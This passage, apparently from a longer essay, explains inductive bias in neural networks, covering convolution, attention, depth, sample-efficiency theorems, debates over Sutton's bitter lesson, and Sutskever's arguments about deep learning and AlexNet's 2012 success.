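A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Suppose a layer turns it into 16 maps of the same height and width, or 16,384 outputs. In a dense (fully connected) layer, every output has its own weight for every input. Two assumptions built into a convolutional layer remove almost all of these weights. Locality means that each output depends only on a small patch, here 3 × 3 pixels or 27 numbers. Weight sharing means that each map uses a single set of 27 weights at all 1,024 positions.

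| Layer | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 3,072 × 16,384 | 50,331,648 |
| Locally connected (locality only) | 27 × 16,384 | 442,368 |
| Convolutional (locality and sharing) | 27 × 16 | 432 |

A convolution is therefore a dense layer in which most weights are zero and the rest repeat. Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023), in *Scaling MLPs*, illustrate this with a 2 × 3 image and a 2 × 2 filter, whose four weights are called *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* here:

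| Filter position | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | *a* | *b* | 0 | *c* | *d* | 0 |
| Right | 0 | *a* | *b* | 0 | *c* | *d* |

The pixels are numbered row by row, and the filter fits in two places. The convolution has four free weights, where a dense layer would have twelve. If someone shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way, a dense network would learn as well as before, but a convolutional network would do much worse, because neighbouring pixels would no longer come from the same part of the original image.

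Weight sharing makes the layer equivariant to shifts. A function *f* is equivariant to a transformation *T* if transforming the input transforms the output in the matching way:

$$f(Tx)=T f(x)$$

A filter that subtracts each pixel from the one to its right turns the five-pixel strip 0 0 5 5 5 into 0 5 0 0, where the 5 marks the edge. If the edge moves one pixel to the right, giving 0 0 0 5 5, the output also shifts, to 0 0 5 0. The outputs add up to 5 in both cases, so a network that ends with such a sum detects the edge wherever it is, a property called invariance. A dense network can acquire invariance too, but only by learning from examples at different positions.

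### What attention builds in

The transformer connects positions by attention. Each position in a text holds a list of numbers, and three learned matrices turn this list into a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. The output at position *i* is a weighted average of the values at all positions:

$$o_i=\sum_j a_{ij}v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_l e^{q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt{d}}}$$

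Here *d* is the length of a query. The weight *a<sub>ij</sub>* is large when the query at *i* matches the key at *j*. Which positions interact therefore depends on the content, whereas in convolution the designer decides this. For example, the word "she" can draw on a name two words back in one sentence and forty words back in another.

Attention still has built-in structure. It uses the same matrices at every position and combines information across positions only through pairwise matches and averages. For a text of 1,000 tokens with 512 numbers each, a dense layer over the whole text would need about 262 billion weights. An attention layer with four 512 × 512 matrices has about one million, whatever the length of the text.

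A plain attention layer assumes nothing about distance or order. Shuffling the tokens shuffles its outputs in the same way, so developers add position information to each token, and the model learns during training how much nearness matters. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats them like words. Bachmann and colleagues note that it lacks the translation equivariance of a convolution, but that using patches and sharing weights among them still suit vision. It therefore still has an inductive bias, though a weaker one than a convolutional network has.

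### Depth and functions made of simpler functions

Convolutional and attention layers both come in stacks, and there is a separate argument for stacking. Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep*, studied functions that consist of simpler functions, such as this one with eight inputs:

$$f=s\big(q(a(x_1,x_2),\,b(x_3,x_4)),\;r(c(x_5,x_6),\,e(x_7,x_8))\big)$$

Each of the seven component functions (*a*, *b*, *c*, *e*, *q*, *r* and *s*) takes only two inputs. Poggio and colleagues compared the number of units that a network needs to approximate a function of *n* inputs to within ε, where *m* measures the function's smoothness:

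$$N_{\text{shallow}}\sim\varepsilon^{-n/m},\qquad N_{\text{deep}}\sim(n-1)\,\varepsilon^{-2/m}$$

With *n* = 8, *m* = 2 and ε = 0.01, and ignoring constant factors, this gives 100 million units for a network with one hidden layer and 700 for a deep network with the same tree structure as the function. The shallow network has to cover an eight-dimensional space, and the number of units grows exponentially with the dimension, whereas the deep network approximates seven functions of two variables. Errors from lower in the tree stay bounded because each component can magnify them only by a limited factor.

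Repeated powers show the same effect. A shallow network can approximate the 1,024th power of a certain polynomial in two variables with 2,049 units. A hierarchical network can do it with 39, because squaring ten times gives the 1,024th power.

The figure for shallow networks is a worst case over all smooth functions of eight inputs, so a shallow network might do better on a particular compositional function. But Poggio and colleagues cite proofs by Matus Telgarsky and others that the gap between shallow and deep networks is exponential for some compositional functions. These results concern whether suitable weights exist and don't address whether training finds them.

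*Position* (2025) proves that every efficiently computable function is a composition of a moderate number of functions with few inputs each. A program that runs in reasonable time can be rewritten as a circuit of moderate size, and each gate reads only a few values. The result makes the assumption behind depth very safe, but it doesn't give a designer the decomposition for a particular problem.

A designer may not need to know the function's structure in advance. In Poggio and colleagues' theorem, the network's structure only has to contain the function's. *New Approximation Results and Optimal Estimation for Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* (2025) goes further with a theorem about learning from examples. When the target function is compositional, the rate at which error falls with more data depends on how many inputs the largest component has, not on the size of the whole input, even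 for fully connected networks. Depth is therefore a broad assumption that suits many problems, unlike a 3 × 3 filter.

### How many examples the right structure saves

Having fewer weights does not by itself explain better generalisation, and a wide enough dense network can imitate any convolutional one. In *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) therefore studied the network and its training procedure together.

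An image made of *d* numbers can be treated as a point in *d*-dimensional space. Applying the same rotation to every point in the training and test sets mixes the pixel values and makes the images unrecognisable to a person. Yet a dense network trained by gradient descent makes the same predictions as before, apart from chance differences, because its random starting weights favour no direction and its updates rotate with the data. This symmetry is a property of the whole training procedure, not of a single layer. A dense network therefore cannot benefit from the fact that the original coordinates were pixels, and it has to be able to learn every rotated version of the task.

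A toy task shows how rotation symmetry can increase the number of examples a network needs. Each input is a list of *d* numbers, all zero except one, which is 1 or −1, and the label is the sign of that number. Because of the symmetry, the prediction for a new input can depend only on how it overlaps with the training inputs. If no training example has its non-zero entry in the same position, the overlap is zero and the prediction is no better than chance. With fewer than *d*/2 examples, this happens for at least half of new inputs, so the error rate is at least a quarter. A model with a single weight shared across all positions could learn the rule from one example.

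The main theorem uses random inputs, each labeled by whether the squared values in its first half add up to more than those in its second half. A dense network needs a number of examples that grows as *d*², while a two-layer convolutional network needs only a constant number. The dense network needs so many because a rotation in *d* dimensions has *d*(*d* − 1)/2 adjustable angles, and each yes/no label supplies at most one bit towards finding them.

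A related theorem covers the task of predicting a weighted sum of the squares of 100 inputs. To reduce the squared error to a tenth of the error from always guessing zero, a dense network needs at least 4,634 examples, while a convolutional network needs at most 100.

Adaptive training methods such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately, break the rotation symmetry. The order of the pixels still makes no difference to how they perform, though, and Li and colleagues proved a smaller gap for them. The task is to distinguish two adjacent white pixels from two separated ones in a one-dimensional image. With 1,000 pixels, a dense network needs at least 100 examples to reach 75% accuracy. A convolutional network that fits nine examples makes no errors, with 99% probability.

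In *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024) object that comparing sums of squares is not much like recognising a cat, so they designed a task closer to vision. An image has *k* patches of *d* numbers each. One patch, chosen at random, contains a fixed pattern or its negative, plus some noise, and the others contain only noise. The label indicates whether the pattern or its negative is present.

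| Network | Examples needed, ignoring noise level, constants and logarithms | With *k* = *d* = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | at least *k*²*d* | 262,144 |
| Locally connected | at least *kd* | 4,096 |
| Convolutional | at most *k* + *d* | 128 |

The dense network needs *k* times as many training examples because it has to learn where the patches are, and *k* times as many again because it has to learn the pattern separately in each patch. Locality removes the first factor, and weight sharing removes the second.

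These savings depend on how well the structure matches the task. According to *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks* (2020), when the pattern always appears in the same place, weight sharing brings no benefit and the whole advantage comes from locality. Poggio and colleagues also credit locality. In their test on CIFAR-10, networks with local connections clearly beat fully connected ones, whether or not the local connections shared weights.

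Natural images also differ from these tasks in that their distant parts resemble each other. *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* (Mori and Weber, 2026) proved that, in a simplified model with *P* unrelated positions, a convolutional network learns exactly *P* times as fast as a locally connected one. When the positions were correlated, this advantage could shrink. With well-chosen step sizes, the locally connected network was ahead early in training and the convolutional one later.

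It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from symmetry itself. Behboodi and Cesa (2024) found in *On the Sample Complexity of One Hidden Layer Networks* that some ways of sharing weights that do not produce equivariance give similar guarantees to those that do.

### Symmetry as a general recipe

Some researchers want to build structure into networks for every kind of data, as convolution does for images. In 2018 Peter Battaglia and colleagues, many of them at DeepMind, proposed graph networks for problems about objects and their relations. A molecule, for example, becomes a graph with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. One learned function updates every edge from the two nodes it joins, and another updates every node from the sum of its edges, so the order of the atoms in the input makes no difference. A dense network would have to learn this, and ten atoms can appear in 3,628,800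 orders. Battaglia and colleagues wanted to combine hand-engineering with learning by building in the assumption that the world consists of objects and relations, and letting training discover how the objects behave.

Michael Bronstein and three co-authors turned this into a general recipe in 2021. The designer lists the transformations that should not change the answer, stacks layers that are equivariant to them, and ends with an invariant step. Shifts lead to convolution, reorderings to graph networks, and rotations in space to networks for molecules and other physical systems. Mori and Weber report that, in theorems on the subject, building in a symmetry typically reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of about the number of transformations in it, which would be 1,024 for the shifts of a 32 × 32 image that wraps around at its edges.

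### Sutton's bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards by trial and error), made the best-known case against this approach. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, starts from the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. Most researchers work as if the amount of computation were fixed, and under that assumption human knowledge is one of the only ways to improve a system. But within slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more computation becomes available. Sutton then makes four claims about the history of AI:

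1. Researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and researchers find it satisfying.
3. In the long run, progress along this path levels off, and the built-in knowledge even gets in the way.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which uses more computation for search and learning.

His cases come from four fields. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. The same happened in Go about 20 years later, with the addition of self-play, in which a program learns from games against itself. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models that did much more computation beat methods based on words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In vision, deep networks replaced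 programs written to find edges or hand-designed features.

Sutton gives two reasons for the third claim. Encoding knowledge takes time away from scaling, and encoded knowledge complicates a method in ways that make extra computation harder to use. He concedes that the two approaches "need not run counter to each other", so the conflict is a tendency in how people work rather than a law. His four cases are all successes picked in hindsight, and he doesn't count projects in which scaling failed or built-in knowledge lasted.

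Sutton recommends more than his historical examples support. He says that because the contents of minds are endlessly complex, researchers should stop building in simple ideas about space, objects or symmetries, and build in only methods that can discover such things. This opposes the programme of Battaglia and Bronstein. Yet he also says that modern vision networks still use convolution and certain invariances. His vision example therefore supports replacing a lot of specific structure with a little general structure, but not removing structure altogether.

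*Reflections On The Bitter Lesson* (2020) takes the middle position that most advances came from inventing structures that could use more computation. Its main example is that a plain 1990s-style dense network could not classify ImageNet with any amount of computation then available, a claim that Bachmann and colleagues later examined. The rise of the transformer fits this view. The transformer has less built-in structure than many of the designs it replaced, and *On the Interplay between Scale and Inductive Bias in Deep Learning* (2025) attributes its adoption to parallel processing of sequences, which let researchers train larger networks on more data. An architecture can matter for how well it uses the hardware as well as for which functions it tends to learn.

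Others expect even less built-in structure to remain. According to *Re-reading The Bitter Lesson*, the computer-vision researcher Vincent Sitzmann predicts that learned representations will replace explicit camera positions, one of the best-established parts of geometric vision.

### The claim that the dataset decides

Sutton's argument is about computation, and Betker (2023) makes a related one about data in *The “it” in AI models is the dataset*. After nearly a year of training generative models at OpenAI, he observed that almost every model with enough weights and training time converges to the same point when trained on the same dataset. Large convolutional image generators, for example, produced the same images as transformer-based ones. He concluded that the dataset alone determines a model's behaviour, and that architecture and optimiser are only means of delivering computation efficiently.

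Betker gives no measurements, and the condition about enough weights and training time is important. The networks in the random-label experiment trained on identical photographs and still differed widely in accuracy on new ones, so the claim is false for small datasets. It is more plausible at large scale, because most new inputs are close to training examples and predictions depend less on a model's biases. But where the data allow several answers, as with the untried bowls of oats, agreement between models has to come from a bias they share. Convolutional networks and vision transformers share some biases, including depth, weight sharing and training by gradient descent. Betker also attributes efficiency to the architecture, and efficiency is much of the benefit that Battaglia and Bronstein see in built-in structure.

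### Brooks on total cost

The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. He points out that convolution, the basis of deep learning's celebrated success in labelling images, is itself a human design for handling objects that can appear anywhere in an image. He thinks making a network learn to do this from data would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude.

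Bachmann and colleagues note that vision transformers, which do not have translation equivariance built in, have outperformed convolutional networks in very large-scale settings. Models can evidently learn this property, and learning it can be worthwhile, but only with enough data and compute.

Brooks also argues that scaling moves human effort elsewhere without removing it. His example is a network that read a stop sign with tape on it as a speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, because they know that stop signs are red and can recognise red in any light. Engineers could build in this ability, called colour constancy, or collect and label enough images to teach it, and Brooks counts both as building in knowledge. Engineers also have to design an architecture and a training routine for each problem.

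That last objection has weakened since 2019. *On the Interplay between Scale and Inductive Bias in Deep Learning* describes how the transformer replaced architectures designed for each type of data, and how training on next-word prediction also helped with tasks such as following instructions and writing code. One design now works for many problems, and nobody has to label the text. But people wrote that text, so Brooks could still count it as human knowledge in another form.

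Brooks's remaining objections concern resources. A person may learn from a handful of examples what a network learns from billions. Only very large companies can afford the biggest training runs. Chips were improving more slowly by 2019, and self-driving cars needed about 2,500 watts for computation, while a human brain needs 20. Sutton's premise concerns the price of computation in general, which can fall even if individual chips improve slowly. Developers have since trained language models with trillions of weights, so slower chips did not stop scaling. But training also became more expensive, and some of this growth came from higher spending as well as cheaper computation, so Brooks's point about total cost still holds.

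The comparison with human learning is harder to use as evidence, because people disagree about what humans start with. *Deep learning structure and innate priors* describes a debate in which the linguist and computer scientist Christopher Manning argued that machines with the right structure could learn with less supervision. LeCun replied that a good enough learner doesn't need imposed structure, and gave the example of the brain, which learns to see without innate convolution.

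### Welling on the supply of data

The machine-learning researcher Max Welling argued that the need for built-in structure depends on how much data is available. In a reply quoted by Clark (2019) in *Import AI 143*, he said that a model with enough data can do without "a lot of human generated inductive bias", but that human knowledge has to fill the gaps when there is too little. He gave self-driving cars as an example of a field with too little data, where he would build in an understanding of physics.

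His argument rests on the bias–variance trade-off, which for predictions of a quantity is an exact formula:

$$\text{expected squared error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}+\text{noise}$$

"Bias" here means the gap between the truth and the learner's average prediction over many possible training sets, which is narrower than its meaning in "inductive bias". Variance is how much the prediction changes from one training set to another. A built-in assumption reduces variance, but it adds bias if it is partly wrong.

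Suppose that a structured learner has an error of 0.01 + 10/*n* after *n* examples, where 0.01 comes from a slightly wrong assumption, and that a flexible learner has an error of 1,000/*n*. (The numbers are invented, and real networks need not follow such simple curves.)

| Examples | Structured learner | Flexible learner |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0110 | 0.1000 |
| 99,000 | 0.0101 | 0.0101 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0010 |

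The structured learner has much lower error at first but higher error after 99,000 examples, much as in Sutton's account of plateaus. If the assumption were exactly right, the 0.01 would disappear, and the flexible learner would need 100 times as many examples to reach any given error. So Sutton's history may be mainly about assumptions that were only roughly true, such as theories of how people play chess, whereas shift symmetry in photographs is closer to exact.

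Sutton's Go example suggests an answer to Welling. A program that plays against itself uses computation to generate data, so it can overcome a shortage of examples. This works in games because the rules determine the correct result of every game, however many the program plays. A car company has no equally reliable source of data on rare accidents unless it has a good simulator, and building one requires much of the physical knowledge that Welling wanted to put into the model.

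### Where the two views part

Both sides can accept that built-in structure and data are partly interchangeable. A summary of *Inductive biases for deep learning of higher-level cognition* describes some inductive biases as "training data in disguise" and adds that their advantage is smaller on large datasets. The theorem of Li and colleagues is consistent with this, since it shows that a dense network needs vastly more examples but doesn't show that it can't learn the task.

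More data cannot replace built-in structure if the data never cover the cases that matter. If every cat in the training set is in the left half of the picture, a convolutional network can still recognise one on the right. A dense network gets no evidence about cats on the right, however many such pictures it is trained on. Sutton's view therefore depends on larger datasets also being more varied. Battaglia emphasised the opposite case, in which a system encounters familiar parts in new combinations.

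Where data can replace a built-in assumption, the dispute is about how much more data that takes. In the tasks with proofs, a model without the assumption needs anywhere from no extra data, when weight sharing doesn't suit the problem, to more data by a factor that grows with the square of the input size. These tasks are all artificial, so the theorems show that large savings are possible but not how large they are for photographs or text.

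The two views differ most over whether computation will keep getting cheaper. If built-in structure cuts the computation needed by a fixed factor of 100, and the price of computation halves every two years, waiting about 13 years would give the same saving. Sutton would wait and work on something else in the meantime. If data is scarce, cheaper computation helps only if it can be used to produce more data.

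The answer also depends on whether structure improves the constant in a scaling law or the exponent. If it improves the exponent, a learner without the structure would fall further behind one with it as both scaled up. Mori and Weber cite a theoretical study by Alessandro Favero and colleagues in which locality determined the exponent and translation invariance did not. This suggests that more data could eventually make up for a lack of translation invariance more easily than for a lack of locality. But the study analyzed kernel methods, which compare inputs by a fixed measure of similarity. A deep network that learns its own features might discover locality from the data.

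## The view that deep learning itself was the breakthrough

Some prominent people in the field think that deep learning itself was the decisive step, and that later work applied it and scaled it up. They regard the network properties debated by researchers who argue about simplicity or built-in structure as details. Their view is mainly about what deserves credit for progress. But the best-developed argument for it, by the researcher Ilya Sutskever, also includes a claim about why trained networks succeed, and that claim depends on inductive bias.

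### One discovery and many applications

Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and former head of Google China, argued in October 2018 that deep learning was the only breakthrough in AI's 70-year history. According to Quartz's *There's only been one AI breakthrough*, he described the headline results in chess, Go and cancer diagnosis as "mere applications" of deep learning. He expected deep learning to remain AI's biggest breakthrough for years and warned his audience not to expect "a zillion discoveries".

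Quartz dates the breakthrough to 2012, but the writer James Somers put it much earlier. In MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017), he reduced the AI of the time to deep learning, and deep learning to the backpropagation work of 1986. If the field depended on one 30-year-old technique, he argued, it might be near the end of a revolution, and progress could level off. It did not, and GPT-3, also trained by backpropagation, appeared three years later.

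Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave an optimistic version of this view in a 2024 essay. The Decoder's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman predicts "Intelligence Age"* reports that he wrote that deep learning worked, that it improved predictably with scale, and that people put more and more resources into it. He called it an algorithm that could "really, truly learn any distribution of data". Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* notes that many technical experts disagreed with his forecast and expected other kinds of machine learning to be needed too.

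Taken literally, Altman's description of deep learning also fits a lookup table, which can learn any distribution from unlimited examples. With limited examples, the no-free-lunch theorem rules out a learner that does well on every problem. Deep learning is remarkable for the narrower reason that this one method needs only a feasible amount of data on a great many real problems.

There is good evidence that deep learning itself was the breakthrough. Hinton's 2015 lecture slides, *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*, describe a translation network by Sutskever and two colleagues that beat the best existing system on its test data after less than one person-year of development. In a 2015 conversation transcribed in Interconnects' *Ilya on deep learning in 2015*, Sutskever called the step from labelling images to translating sentences "mainly a technicality".

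### Sutskever's argument

Sutskever helped to build the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, and he later co-founded OpenAI. In the mid-2010s he argued that success with deep learning was close to inevitable. Sutskever, in *A Brief Overview of Deep Learning* (2015), starts from two requirements. A model must be powerful enough to represent a good solution, and an algorithm must be able to find that solution. For perception, his argument goes roughly as follows:

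1. A human neuron fires at most about 100 times a second, yet people recognise a face or an object in about a tenth of a second. The brain must therefore do it in about ten steps, with many neurons working in parallel at each step.
2. An artificial network with about ten layers can also take ten parallel steps. So some network of that depth can do the task, if its weights have the right values.
3. Gradient descent finds good weights, given enough labelled examples.
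4. Training a large, deep network on enough data will therefore succeed.

Sutskever told David Beyer, in O'Reilly's *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries* (2015), that anyone who trains a very large and deep network on a lot of data will "almost necessarily succeed". Guerzhoy and Zhang adapted his slides for a course in Toronto in *Success is the only possible outcome* (2018), where they describe success as "guaranteed" with a large enough network, labelled dataset and budget for graphics processors.

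### Whether ten layers are enough

The step from neurons to layers assumes that a neuron computes no more in one firing than one artificial unit does. If each neuron computed as much as a small network, imitating ten firings could take far more than ten layers. Sutskever acknowledged this in 2015, but added that real neurons might also turn out to be weaker than artificial ones. He called the ten-layer claim a plausible hypothesis, not a scientific fact.

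The argument also covers only tasks that people do quickly. At 100 firings a second, the brain can take 360,000 sequential steps in an hour, so the fact that people can find a mathematical proof in that time is no reason to think that a ten-layer network could. Sutskever himself made a related point to Beyer, saying that depth gives networks their power because it is the sequential part of the computation, and that models capable of more sequential steps should do even better.

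Speed limits the number of layers but not the number of units in each. Sutskever replied that the brain is not exponentially large, so the artificial network need not be either. This limit is very loose, since Hinton puts the brain's connections at about 10<sup>14</sup>, over a million times more than the 60 million weights of the 2012 network. The argument made it reasonable to try such a network, but did not show that 60 million weights would be enough.

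There is other evidence that a few layers can do a lot. A network with two hidden layers and a modest number of units can sort *N* numbers of *N* bits each, a result that shocked Sutskever. He then found it easy to train a small network to sort ten six-bit numbers. The 2012 image-recognition network had eight layers, while the best ones had between 20 and 25 convolutional layers by early 2015, so roughly ten layers were enough for good results but not for the best ones.

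### What the training step takes for granted

Gradient descent may fail to find good weights even when they exist. Finding the best weights is NP-hard even for some networks with three hidden units, which means that no known algorithm does it in reasonable time in every case. Sutskever therefore called the practical success of gradient descent, which no theory predicted, the "main pillar of deep learning".

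Sutskever also reported a failure on the parity problem, which is to determine whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. He trained networks to solve it for 25 and 29 bits but never succeeded for 31, although a network with 31 hidden units can solve the 31-bit case. In that network, unit *k* switches on if at least *k* of the bits are ones, and the output adds the first unit, subtracts the second, adds the third and so on. The total is 1 for an odd count and 0 for an even one.

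He suspected that gradient descent starts with obvious correlations between input and output and builds on them to find subtler ones. Parity has no obvious correlations, because flipping any bit reverses the answer, and no weighted sum of the bits correlates with the answer. He did not claim that learning parity on longer strings was impossible, and he wondered whether larger initial weights would have helped.

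Training on ordinary problems can fail for similar reasons. In the early 2000s, most researchers believed that gradient descent could not train a network with ten hidden layers, and their experiments supported this. In the conversation that Interconnects transcribes, Sutskever attributes the failures to the size of the random initial weights. If each layer halves the signal, less than a thousandth of it is left after ten layers. The output then has almost no relationship to the input, and gradient descent can only improve an existing relationship.

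A network that trains successfully must also do well on new examples. To explain why it would, Sutskever relied on a version of the capacity account that the random-label experiment later undermined. A network with *N* weights of 32 bits each has at most 2<sup>32*N*</sup> possible settings. Sutskever credits the computer scientist Leslie Valiant with a theorem showing that training error and test error will be close once the number of examples exceeds the logarithm of that count by a small constant factor. He summarised this as 32*N* examples, or 4*N* if only four bits of each weight matter.

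The 2012 network had far less data than this:

| | Images |
|---|---|
| Needed at 32 bits per weight | 1,920,000,000 |
| Needed at 4 bits per weight | 240,000,000 |
| Available for training | 1,200,000 |

The network generalised even though it had at least 200 times too few examples. Hinton recommends in his slides that people with enough computing power always use many more weights than labels. He compares this to the brain, which has about 100,000 connections for every second of a person's life.

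So the amount of data does not explain why training found a network that works on new photographs, when many others would have fitted the training set. Some inductive bias must have favoured it. Sutskever's essay contains two candidates, although he doesn't present them that way. He describes training as a climb from easy correlations to harder ones, which is an optimiser bias. When he applies the argument to object recognition, he proposes a convolutional network, which has locality and weight sharing built in.

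He also advises readers to shift and rotate their training images, and to use dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting. *Deep stuff about deep learning?* (2015) likewise attributes part of the field's success to choices that the general recipe leaves open, such as the nonlinear step and the constraints on the weights.

These choices can determine how well a network generalises. Zhang and colleagues' fully connected networks fitted the true training labels as well as a convolutional network did, but were far less accurate on new photographs. The fully connected networks may have needed more data, as a defender of Sutskever could argue, but how much they needed would then depend on their bias. A guarantee of success with "enough" data is uninformative until someone specifies the amount. Guerzhoy and Zhang's slides reflect this gap by describing why deep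 networks generalise as partly an open question.

### What Sutskever says now

In *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Sutskever a decade after the essay. By then Sutskever had left OpenAI and co-founded another company, Safe Superintelligence. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said research was now the priority again. He thought that 100 times more scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform everything.

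Sutskever thought the most fundamental problem was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. Evolution might have prepared people for tasks that involve vision or movement, but hardly for mathematics or programming, which are too recent. He concluded that people probably have a better general way of learning, not just a complicated set of inherited assumptions. He said he had ideas about the principle behind it but could not discuss them freely. According to The Decoder (2025), he later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing.

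Sutskever still believes in deep learning. When Patel asked whether a network could learn a value function, an estimate partway through a task of how well it is going, Sutskever replied that the doubt showed a lack of faith in deep learning. But his view of how a network gets from data to good predictions has changed. In 2015 he said people knew that learning from labelled examples works because test error is close to training error when there is a lot of data. He already considered learning from less data a huge open problem, and he now thinks the poor generalisation of current models is the central one. He also returned to his old caveat that human neurons may compute more than people think, which could make the problem harder.

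His company has not published results that would let others judge these ideas. In July 2026, when the company announced a deal for a large supply of Nvidia processors, Sutskever said it had "research that is worthy of scaling up". SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) noted that the company had not released any notable model or paper. A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that a product might be close.

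### What came together in 2012

Anyone who calls backpropagation the breakthrough has to explain why it took so long to become widely successful. Several people invented it independently in the 1970s and 1980s. In the mid-1990s banks used LeCun's networks to read cheques, but researchers who tried networks on larger and more complex images had little success, and most of the field moved on to other methods.

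Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* credits the revival partly to two projects whose leaders weren't trying to improve neural networks. One was ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled images that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li began in 2007. Her team calculated that selecting and labelling the images with student helpers would take more than 18 years, but Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, cut this to two years. The other was CUDA, software that Nvidia announced in 2006 to let programmers use its graphics processors for general calculation. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had uses such as weather simulation in mind.

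Li turned part of ImageNet into an annual contest with 1,000 classes. Support vector machines, which separate classes using features that training does not change, won in 2010 and 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered a convolutional network, now known as AlexNet. They trained it on two graphics processors, hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor would have allowed. An entry got an image wrong if the correct class was not among its five guesses. Hinton's slides give these error rates:

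| Entry | Error |
|---|---|
| University of Toronto (AlexNet) | 16.4% |
| University of Tokyo | 26.1% |
| University of Oxford | 26.9% |
| INRIA and Xerox | 27.0% |
| University of Amsterdam | 29.5% |

Other accounts put the winning margin at 10.8 points instead of 9.7. Either margin over expert teams in the same contest is large enough to be strong evidence for Lee's view, because a large collection of images was evidently not enough without the right method.

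A comparison with the 1990s supports the opposite view. AlexNet's architecture differed little from LeCun's earlier networks. A network that LeCun described in 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 weights, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million. In the early 1990s LeCun had neither the processors nor enough images to train such a large network. Li herself describes 2012 as the first time that neural networks, big data and graphics processors came together.

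### Small improvements and later breakthroughs

Hinton says in his slides that researchers had drawn the wrong conclusions about why backpropagation disappointed them in 1986. He blames labelled datasets that were thousands of times too small, computers that were millions of times too slow, badly chosen initial weights, and the wrong nonlinear function.

More data and faster machines removed the first two obstacles, but the other two required new ideas, however modest. Switching to the ReLU takes one line of code, and Hinton says it makes deep networks much easier to train. The 2012 network used ReLUs in every hidden layer and dropout in its fully connected layers, which held most of the weights. Its success came from a combination of changes, and the contest result doesn't show how much each contributed.

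Andrej Karpathy, in *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, goes further and gives most of the credit for the 2012 ImageNet result to people outside the field. He thinks LeCun would have found the architecture and training algorithm very familiar in 1989. Since then, thousands of engineers had made chips faster and hard drives bigger, and had built the image search and the crowdsourcing site that ImageNet relied on. Karpathy credits the Toronto team with the "final assembly" and sees tens of thousands of small eureka moments in the story rather than a single big one. A reader of his post compares the case to James Watt's steam engine, which worked reliably only after John Wilkinson found a way to bore accurate cylinders.

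Somers also thought that most of the big leaps after backpropagation were technical improvements, which fits his claim that the underlying idea stayed the same. A long series of such improvements could mean that no single idea was decisive, or that one idea was good enough to reward decades of engineering.

Major later ideas would be a more serious problem for Lee. In MIT Technology Review's *AI pioneer Geoff Hinton* (2020), Hinton said that deep learning would eventually be able to do everything, but only after "quite a few conceptual breakthroughs". He gave the transformer as an example and said the field would need "a bunch more" like it, along with a massive increase in scale. So Hinton, who has as much reason as anyone to regard deep learning as the one discovery, counts at least one later idea as a breakthrough too.

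Sutskever's recollections partly support both sides. He told Patel that the experiments in the original transformer paper used at most 64 graphics processors, so researchers could test a major idea without the largest computers. Patel replied that the transformer became the standard only after it had worked at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. Sutskever said that people with good ideas in the 1990s could build only small demonstrations, which convinced nobody.

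### What counts as one idea

Lee and Hinton may disagree less about history than about how to count breakthroughs. Lee can call the transformer an application of deep learning because developers train its many layers together by gradient descent, while Hinton can call it a breakthrough because attention was a new way to represent the meanings of words. Which description is better depends on what the original idea was.

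Somers chose backpropagation as the breakthrough, and it is the easiest candidate to define. It is only an efficient way to compute how each weight affects the error. It also works on a network with one hidden layer, and it has nothing to do with whether the trained network generalises. If backpropagation was the breakthrough, it came decades before 2012. It was also invented more than once, so no single inventor was indispensable, even if the method was.

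The idea of deep networks is even older. By 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved severe limits on what networks without hidden layers could do, theorists knew that more layers would help in principle, but nobody knew how to train them.

Learned features come closest to explaining what deep networks do that support vector machines don't, and Wilson credits them with most of the difference. But researchers also found ways to learn features without training all the layers together from the start. In the 2000s Hinton and others trained deep networks one layer at a time on unlabelled data and used backpropagation only for the final adjustments. In 2009 such a network had an error rate of 23.0% on a standard speech recognition test, against 24.4% for the best previous system. In his slides, Hinton calls this layer-by-layer method a "breakthrough" that made deep learning efficient,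 but he also says that training can work without it, though it helps when labelled data are scarce.

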